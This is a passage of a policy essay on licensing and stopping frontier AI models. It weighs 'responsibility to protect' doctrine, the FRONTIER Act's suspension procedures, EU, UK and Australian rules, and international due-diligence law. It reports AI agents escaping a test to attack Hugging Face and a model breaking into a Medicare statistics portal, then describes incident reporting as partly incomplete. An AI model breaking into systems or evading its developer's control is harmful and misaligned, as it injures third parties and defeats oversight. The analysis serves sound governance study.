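Roberts explains that this choice may be less free than it looks, because people often accept a company's terms when the alternatives are poor or switching is difficult, not because they agree with them. This describes someone choosing a phone better than someone choosing among several chatbots, but it does apply to an employee whose company has picked the model.

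Third parties are harder to fit into the doctrine. Roberts gives the example of police forces that buy software to predict who will commit crimes. The people the software singles out have not agreed to its use. The 2005 commitment mainly concerns a state's duty to its own population, but these people are more like the neighbours of a dangerous state than its citizens.

Luban's proposal, which he calls responsibility to humanity (R2H), offers a better model. Each state would take account of people outside its borders when it acts. Luban borrows the lawyer Eyal Benvenisti's comparison of the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large, isolated estate, and of sovereignty today to owning a small flat in a building with two hundred families. He adds that businesses can accept the same responsibility.

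This would cover Hugging Face, but Luban acknowledges that such responsibilities are not yet legal obligations. A developer's duty to strangers has a firmer basis in ordinary negligence law, which often requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. Shany (2025), in *Big Tech Companies' Obligations under International Human Rights Law*, examines three attempts to extend human rights law to large technology companies and identifies a "problem of fit" between that law and the digital world. A licensing statute can avoid much of this problem by specifying whom it protects. Replacing "population" with "people whom the model puts at risk" does not weaken the argument in any important way.

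### Atrocities and lesser harms

The 2005 commitment covers four kinds of mass atrocity, and most writing about the doctrine and technology keeps to those four. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Perils of Loosening Hate Speech Protections* (2025) is about social media companies retreating from content moderation. *Attributing Responsibility to Big Tech for Mass Atrocity* (2024) considers companies such as Meta, whose platforms carried hateful speech before and during atrocities in Myanmar and Ethiopia. A break-in at Hugging Face, or a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses, is far below the scale of a mass atrocity.

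The reply is that governments set such a high threshold because the remedy might be war. An unjustified invasion kills people, while an unjustified refusal of a licence usually results in a developer losing money and its customers losing some months of use. A milder remedy can therefore have a lower threshold. Luban similarly extends responsibility beyond the four crimes but makes the normal response legal and political, not military.

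This reply works, but it drops the most distinctive part of the Responsibility to Protect and keeps only the general principle that a more drastic response needs a more serious reason.

A high threshold may still make sense for binding international rules. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) would limit these to extreme dangers that cross borders, such as loss of control over frontier systems, and to systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. It compares this with the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system and left other banks to national rules. Under that approach, a national authority could deal with a model that gives wrong drug doses, while an international body handled one that might escape its developer's control.

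The fifth step is the weakest. When the United States fails to restrain a developer, the failure calls into question the country's own claim to non-interference, not the developer's. Poor supervision of a developer also does not amount to "manifestly failing" to protect a population from atrocities. Other countries can still offer help, share warnings and keep the model out of their own markets, but the doctrine gives them no authority over the developer.

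### What carries over and what does not

| Element | In the doctrine for states | For frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional authority | A government earns its authority by protecting people | A developer may deploy a model only while it protects users and third parties |
| Order of responsibility | The state acts first and outsiders are the backstop | The developer acts first, but the state supervises from the start |
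| Help before coercion | Other states offer training or mediation | The authority shares warnings and testing methods before it imposes penalties, unless the danger is urgent |
| A stated threshold | Four crimes and a state that is "manifestly failing" | The law says which test results or incidents lead to which response |
| Proportionate response | No more force than protection requires | The authority blocks one dangerous use before it suspends the whole model, if that is enough |
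| High threshold for intervention | Only mass atrocities can justify force | Does not carry over, because lesser harms can justify licence conditions |
| Security Council's role | The Council authorises force case by case | Does not carry over, because a national authority decides and courts review it |

The Security Council would be a particularly poor judge of frontier models. Most of them come from the United States and China, and either country could veto action against its own developers.

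Current American practice has no stated threshold. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that the recent agreements don't specify when a company has broken its commitments or which agency would decide. "Manifestly failing" would be a bad phrase to copy, since governments have argued over it for two decades. A licence could instead require a test to stop when an AI agent reaches any computer outside the laboratory without permission.

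Helping developers before coercing them could easily be neglected, as the doctrine's second pillar has been. A service that warned developers about a newly discovered way for models to escape their test environments might prevent more harm than a government order to shut down a famous model, but the order would attract far more attention.

None of the five surviving elements is unique to this doctrine, since a good food inspector follows all of them. The comparison with states is most useful when the government itself becomes the danger, because the example of the food inspector no longer helps there.

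### A model that harms only consenting users

In a hypothetical case, a developer offers a companion chatbot to adults. The developer checks ages, explains that some users become dependent on the chatbot, and makes accounts easy to delete. Some customers still stay up all night talking to it, and a few lose their jobs. Nobody outside the service is at risk.

The developer has some power over these customers' well-being, so the first two premises partly apply. But the customers accepted this particular danger and can leave. Licence conditions should ensure that their consent is informed and that they can leave in practice, for example by requiring the developer to test whether customers understand the warning and to let them export their conversations to another service. If the developer meets those conditions, the argument does not justify refusing a licence.

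The doctrine of sovereignty as responsibility is little help here, because nobody thinks a population can consent to a massacre. Consumer law is a better guide. Responsibility does not need to pass to other countries, which can set different rules for their own residents.

In practice, the harm often goes beyond the risks the customer accepted. Someone who accepts the risk of losing sleep over a chatbot has not accepted the risk that it will encourage suicide, and a parent who loses a job because of it may harm children who never used it. Once either happens, the developer can no longer rely on the customer's consent.

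### A state that presses for an unsafe release

Suppose a defence ministry wants a new model immediately, but the developer's tests show that the model sometimes attacks computers unrelated to its task. The ministry threatens to cancel the developer's contracts if the developer waits to fix the problem.

The nearest real example is Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, although that dispute was about safeguards the company insisted on keeping, not an unfinished model. The US defence department normally uses this designation for foreign entities it considers threats, according to the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*.

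Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Congress should act but was slow, and that meanwhile his company could judge what its models could do reliably. Compact's *Big Tech’s War on Democracy* finds his claim to act for the American people outlandish, because companies pursue their own interests while public institutions represent the popular will. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* also rejects "private sovereignty" over national security, particularly in a crisis when a government needs reliable cooperation.

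Both are right that a developer has no mandate to make defence policy, but it does not need one to refuse to sell an unfinished product. A licence permits a developer to deploy a model but does not oblige it to. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, but a minister's urgency does not change how often the model attacks outside computers.

The fourth step of the argument assumes that the state is a more reliable protector than the developer, but it is less reliable when the government is the customer. The licence conditions should therefore bind government customers too, and an authority independent of the ministry should decide whether the model meets them. A minister who thinks an emergency justifies an exception should have to obtain it under a statute and defend it in court.

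A developer could also use safety as an excuse to resist a legitimate demand, such as a request for its incident records. The argument for refusing to release a dangerous model is that refusal reduces the risk to third parties. That argument would not justify hiding records, which usually increases the risk.

### A state that seizes a model in the name of protection

Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs must not control it. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) replies that every technological revolution brings calls for central control or public ownership in the name of safety. The long history of such calls is a reason to ask what a seizure would achieve that a suspension could not, though it does not show that this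 call is wrong.

Suppose a developer loses control of a powerful model and its government takes the weights, the servers and the staff. Under the argument reconstructed above, the developer has lost only its freedom to deploy the model. Luban makes the same point about despotic states, which cannot invoke sovereignty against criticism and sanctions but keep their protection from military aggression.

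The 2001 commission's criteria for intervention are more useful here than the 2005 text. A seizure would count as a last resort only if lesser measures, such as suspending the model and cutting its servers off from the internet, could not contain the danger. Those measures might not be enough if the developer had collapsed or thieves were about to take the weights. The requirement of proportionate means would limit officials to securing the model. If they began using it for surveillance or hacking, they would no longer meet the criterion of right intention.

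The state should also have to end its control. American bank regulators offer a partial precedent, because they can take over a failed bank, protect its insured depositors, and sell or close it. For a frontier model, a statute could set a date by which officials must return the weights, transfer them to a qualified developer, or destroy them.

An American president could not safely rely on a claim of emergency alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he lacked the authority to do so without Congress.

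Permanent public ownership raises a different problem, because a government that earns money from a model has a reason to approve it. Sharing out AI's profits can therefore conflict with strengthening public oversight, and *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes forms of ownership that do the first from those that do the second. If the government also runs the model, third parties lose a protector, because the developer is now the same organisation that should step in first when the developer fails.

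People abroad might lose the most. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use superior AI to violate their sovereignty. One suggestion is to write respect for sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave, so that the model would refuse to help with such violations. The paper concedes that training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. A government that had seized the model could also rewrite the specification, so other countries would need a way to check that it had not.

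## When the state may stop a model: thresholds and procedures in law

A stop power lets a government suspend or restrict a dangerous model without seizing it. Congress has never created one for AI, so in June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic's models instead. The European Union has had a stop power since August 2026, and politicians in Washington and London have proposed several more.

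A law that lets the state stop a model must specify how much danger officials have to show and how soon a court can overrule them. Officials can act early under a loose test, but developers will struggle to predict when a model might be stopped. A stricter test may keep officials from acting until people have been hurt.

### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The most detailed American proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would apply to models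 trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
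- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Falls in share prices do not count as property damage. The bill also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. If a defence department pressed for an unfinished model and then used it lawfully, the secretary could not rely on section 8 to stop that use.

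The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable possibility of the harm. Read literally, this definition could let the secretary act on a serious possibility that exists today, even if the disaster might be a year away. A developer would reply that "imminent" must add something to "catastrophic risk", and that the word suggests the disaster has to be close. A judge might agree. Congress could settle this by stating whether the risk or the harm has to be close.

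### From a provisional order to a final one

The secretary must begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time for that, the secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
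| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary's decision, if the developer waited until day 10 to ask |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the secretary renews it |
| 224 | A 90-day renewal lapses unless the secretary renews it again |

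A developer can speed this up by requesting a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. If the developer asks on day 0, the secretary should therefore decide by day 30, and must then issue a final order by day 37 or let the model run. After a late decision, the secretary can still issue a final order, but only while the provisional order is in force. If the secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order ends, no final order can replace it, and the secretary cannot start again on the same facts.

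At the hearing, the secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the secretary chooses the hearing officer, so the department is in effect reviewing itself.

A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding on current facts each time. The developer can ask the secretary to lift an order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed.

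Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final order. A federal district court in Washington would then set a schedule within 10 days of the developer's lawsuit, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The court could overturn the order only if it was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges would decide whether the secretary had reasoned properly from the evidence, not whether they would have made the same decision.

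So developers could lose a model for about six weeks without an ordinary court looking at the case. In the earlier hypothetical example, with benefits of $200 million a month and a possible disaster costing $50 billion, a 45-day suspension would cost about $300 million. It would be worth that if it reduced the chance of the disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. A real emergency would easily meet that threshold, but the secretary alone would judge whether there was one. A better rule might let the secretary act alone for a week or two and then require a judge's approval.

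The secretary must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones, so people the model endangers might not learn of the danger until the sixth week.

Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation can bring up to 10 years in prison. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds people other than the developer only if they know about the order and act with the developer, so someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model and runs it alone may continue.

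### Closing the other routes

No federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under Section 8. A court could not enforce an order issued any other way, and the developer could sue to have it declared invalid.

The sponsors introduced this clause a few weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, but it might not have prevented those controls. Officials could have said that they were keeping the models away from foreign intelligence services, not responding to an imminent risk. The clause does cover action taken "in substantial part" because of imminent risk, so a court could look beyond the official explanation. The clause would help less with informal pressure, because only the developer can sue, and a developer that agrees to a request, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6, is unlikely to do so.

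### Licences for evaluators

The FRONTIER Act creates licences for the organisations that check developers, not for the developers themselves. An independent verification organisation would need a licence from the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security. It would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining how it tests models and what corrections it would recommend.

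Very large developers would have to hire one of these organisations. The bill defines them as companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI. The evaluator would examine internal use as well as released models, in a repeating cycle:

1. At least every six months, the evaluator sends its report to the department and the developer at the same time.
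2. The developer has 14 days to tell the evaluator what it will change.
3. The evaluator has seven days to give its opinion on whether those changes are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department its response, including that opinion.

A negative opinion does not require the developer to withdraw the model. The bill fines a developer for refusing access, missing a report or misleading the department, but not for failing the evaluator's test. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary then decides whether to use section 8.

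Another clause would require large developers, a group that includes smaller companies than the ones above, to register. They could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which covers only who the company is, where it works, who owns it and whom officials should contact. This is not a licence, because nobody has to approve the model. The fine for ignoring the requirement is $10,000 a day, which would matter little to a company with a billion-dollar budget.

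The attorney general has one indirect way to stop a release. Large developers must write and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. If a company broke its own rule against deployment, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the rule. But the company writes the framework and can change it, subject to minimum standards from the department.

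### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

The evaluator has to judge whether a developer's protective measures are enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a cost-benefit test, unlike the German standard in *Kalkar*.

The test compares releasing the model with never releasing it, but the practical choice is often between releasing it now and releasing it after more work. With the same invented numbers, a model with $2.4 billion of lifetime benefits and a possible $50 billion disaster would pass if the probability of disaster was below 4.8%, but a three-month delay for testing was the better choice at any probability above 1.6%. At 3%, the expected value is $900 million for immediate release and $1,425 million for delay.

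Like the earlier calculation, the test also lets customers' gains cancel out harm to strangers.

Evaluators have mixed incentives. The department must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out to fail the test, unless the evaluator had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This gives evaluators a good reason to report faults. But the developer hires the evaluator, the same arrangement that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat, and the bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to the department. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, not for carelessness, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

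### The other proposals in Washington

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, uses almost the same figures but would make the Commerce Department go to a federal judge to stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical and nuclear weapons. The draft would likewise override certain state laws and stop other federal agencies from suspending models.

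Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft does give the government less power, but getting a judge's order need not be slow. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. The department would find it harder to have its evidence ready, since it could not act on its own preliminary judgement. A developer that distrusts the secretary would favour the draft because of that restriction.

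A competing House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to stop a model to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

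Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill would not have covered that incident. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI never offered its prototype to others, and the agents escaped from a test. The bill also requires an operator to have earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year, so it might not cover a new system during the months when least is known about it.

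Congress would also need to coordinate the two House bills. The FRONTIER Act would bar other agencies from acting on imminent catastrophic risk unless a law expressly refers to section 8. If both bills passed as introduced, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security shutdown order was unenforceable.

Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a further power to block the release of unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court. Because a duty of care applies before anything has gone wrong, it could cover careless testing that a stop order would come too late to catch. But the senators published no text and disagreed about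 who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Cruz said the committee could consider a bill only after the November election.

OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules built on voluntary commitments, but in September the company called for mandatory national rules. According to TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation*, these would include independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. This is a significant concession, since OpenAI would have to obey the rules. How much they would protect third parties depends on details such as what would trigger a slowdown or stop and whether an outsider could enforce it.

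### State laws and the rewriting of the FRONTIER Act

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as the FRONTIER Act, but only to decide what developers must disclose. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and send the state government summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no official the power to suspend a model.

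New York came closer to a stop rule with a bill, passed by its legislature in 2025, that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that ban from the final version, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires disclosure and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's frontier law also centres on disclosure. State officials who want to halt development therefore have to ask a court for an order under general law, as Florida has done under its consumer statute.

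As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. That would displace much of what California and New York have enacted. States could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers and laws that protect minors, so most of Florida's claims could probably continue.

Trahan is now changing this part. On November 19 she released a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not been published ten days later. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and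 Trahan may go ahead without him. Since the current Congress ends in January, she will probably have to reintroduce the bill in a House that her party controls.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

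Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to comply with the act or, if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these measures, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. This gives a cooperative developer a chance to solve the problem, but it suits risks that develop slowly better than emergencies.

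A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. Civil penalties under the FRONTIER Act would take 120 days to reach that amount. The developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, which normally stays in force while the courts consider the case.

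Under the EU's AI Act, systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if it comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The act sets no minimum number of deaths. The EU's 2025 code of practice for developers lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The act's main gap is internal use, because it does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could ask a developer about a model already on sale, but its powers would not cover a prototype like the one chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

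### The British committee's proposal

*Guardrails for growth*, the November report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law, including that no authority can halt a model's deployment and that developers need not provide safety evidence before release. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and each judges its own models.

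A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* sets out the regulator's proposed powers. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

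Before deploying a high-risk system, a developer would have to produce a safety assessment for independent scrutiny. A major change in the system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. These rules would shift much of the burden of proof to the developer, but they would amount to a licence only if the developer had to wait for the regulator's approval.

The government has not accepted the plan, and the companies' cooperation remains voluntary. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 30 and wrote afterwards that Burnham had picked up many of the report's principles (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One of Burnham's four "guardrails" is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. According to 10 Downing Street, he also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

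| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act | UK committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk to over 50 people or $1 billion of property | Foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale | Restriction is necessary and appropriate | Risk beyond limits that ministers set |
| Who decides | Secretary of commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | European Commission | New regulator |
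| Proof | Preliminary judgement, then a written finding | Evidence that satisfies the judge | Commission justifies its decision, often after an evaluation | Developer supports its safety claims |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day terms | Set by the judge | No fixed term | While nobody can control the risk |
| Court review | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | Before the model stops | After the decision | Right of challenge, still to be defined |
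| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Mostly excluded | Covered |

### Harms below the threshold

The American thresholds leave out most harm to users. Suppose 60 people kill themselves over a year after a companion chatbot encourages them to. Although more than 50 people died, the deaths would fall outside the thresholds because they happened in 60 separate incidents and involved no weapon, cyberattack or escaped model. The FRONTIER Act would also not cover a chatbot that injured thousands of patients with wrong drug doses. The European Commission might be able to act in both cases if it could link the harm to the model's advanced capabilities.

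Counting incidents is also a problem when the victims are third parties. If AI agents stole $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, the total loss would be $1.2 billion. The secretary could rely on that figure only by treating the thefts as one incident, and a developer would argue that they were 600,000 separate incidents.

Victims of smaller harms can sue, and attorneys general can ask for injunctions under consumer law. A high threshold makes sense for an order that shuts down a whole model for every customer, but section 8 sets the same threshold for much milder orders, such as blocking one feature or one group of customers. A graded law would be better because it could let an official restrict a single feature after evidence of serious, repeated harm to users, with a quick appeal, and keep full suspension for catastrophes.

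The July break-in falls between these cases. It did far less than $1 billion in damage to Hugging Face, so to stop the tests under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have had to show a real prospect of much greater harm. The secretary could arguably have done so, given how many agents had joined the attack.

### Whether an imminence test acts too late

Even a broad reading of "imminent" helps only if officials know about the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident, including loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. On July 5, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over the package server. If that counted as loss of control, the report was due by July 8, three days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. An order could then have prevented the attack.

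But the bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident missed its significance. If the 72 hours began on July 20, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, the report was due ten days after the intrusion had ended. A clearer trigger, such as any agent reaching a computer it has no permission to use, would make such a delay less likely. The British committee would also require developers to report near misses, which might have alerted officials to the May and June warnings.

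Officials may also see an attack without knowing which model to stop. Burnham said the government was treating a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions as AI-enabled, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A FRONTIER Act order must name a developer and a model, so officials could not issue one in a case like that until they had identified both.

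A looser trigger would also be dangerous, because the secretary can act for weeks before a court hears the case. A power that broad should require more than unease about a model. The imminence test is a reasonable limit on an emergency order, but it is a problem if that order is the only way to stop a release, because ordinary doubts about a model then have no legal effect until there is an emergency.

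The FRONTIER Act would let the developer of an open-weight model publish its risk report with the weights. A very large developer's evaluator might have warned the department earlier, but smaller developers would not need an evaluator. If officials first learned of the danger from the report, an order to take the files down would not remove copies already made. The state would therefore need the report some weeks before release.

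## The international community as the backstop when a state fails to protect

On June 18, 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, during one of the company's internal tests. Australian officials had no power over the test, and no American official had to approve it. When a state does not restrain its AI developers, people abroad depend on their own government, or on several governments acting together.

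### The Medicare break-in

OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the server for Medicare's statistics portal carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read internal files and created a small test file on the server. The portal holds only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

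Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by August 12, while reviewing old test runs. On September 10, twelve weeks after the intrusion, they emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the message the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until September 19.

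OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the nine-day delay inside the Australian government also matters. A law that makes developers report within hours achieves little if the report then sits in a government inbox. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers used to need about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now need about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

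OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. In its September email, the company said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public apology on September 29 it said that the model had. The government's first account may also have been too mild. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' visits to three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later apologised for unauthorised access to government websites in general.

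Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That is right for a first warning, but the government that receives it still needs a way to check what the warning leaves out.

### Australia's plan

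The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required officials to examine how developers should report incidents and whether existing offences and penalties were strong enough to deter them. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations, but it did not publish the findings behind them.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the reviewers only asked the government to "consider" it, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). They also asked officials to explore a new offence for a developer whose model does harm and who "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

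On the same day the government announced binding rules for every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia. The law firm Piper Alderman lists six proposed duties in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026):

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
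- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It has not said which companies the rules would cover or how quickly they would have to report. It also has not proposed requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the plan is not yet a licensing scheme.

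Because the security duty covers development, the rules could formally apply to a test in California, but checking that test is harder. Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has since published its final report. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to laboratories, and suggests that laboratories abroad could satisfy this through the international network of AI safety institutes. An American institute might then inspect an American laboratory on Australia's behalf, but only while the US government agreed.

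None of this would punish anyone for the June break-in. No court has considered whether the agent broke the law, and the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics' report that the agent broke no current law therefore goes further than the evidence. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that in September Marles said the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken. A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove intent, since nobody at OpenAI told the model to break in.

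Australia could therefore investigate, repair its servers, refuse to buy from OpenAI and set rules for its own market, but it could not stop the next test.

### What the United States owed Australia

International law treats a company's acts as those of its home state only if the state directed, controlled or adopted them. The United States may be at fault for failing to prevent a company on its territory from breaking into the Medicare portal, but not for the break-in itself.

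The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The court explained what this general rule requires for industrial dangers in *Pulp Mills* (2010), in which Argentina sued Uruguay over two planned pulp mills on the river between them. It held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment.

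This is a duty of due diligence, so a state can meet it and still fail to prevent harm. The state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor both public and private operators. It must also make sure somebody assesses the impact of any project that risks significant cross-border harm before the project goes ahead.

In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by authorising two mills before informing the river commission it shares with Argentina. But Argentina could not prove that Uruguay had failed to control pollution, and the court refused to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. The one mill that had been built stayed open. A licensing authority can require a developer to show that its model is safe, but a foreign government that brings a case to this court usually has to prove the breach itself,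 and much of the evidence about a model will be inside a company it cannot search.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice applied the duty to prevent cross-border harm to a problem that many countries cause together. It called the standard of due diligence stringent and said that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate private companies' emissions. How much a state must do depends partly on its capabilities. By that reasoning, the United States would have a greater duty than most countries to prevent harm from AI, because it has both the leading developers and many of the people able to supervise them.

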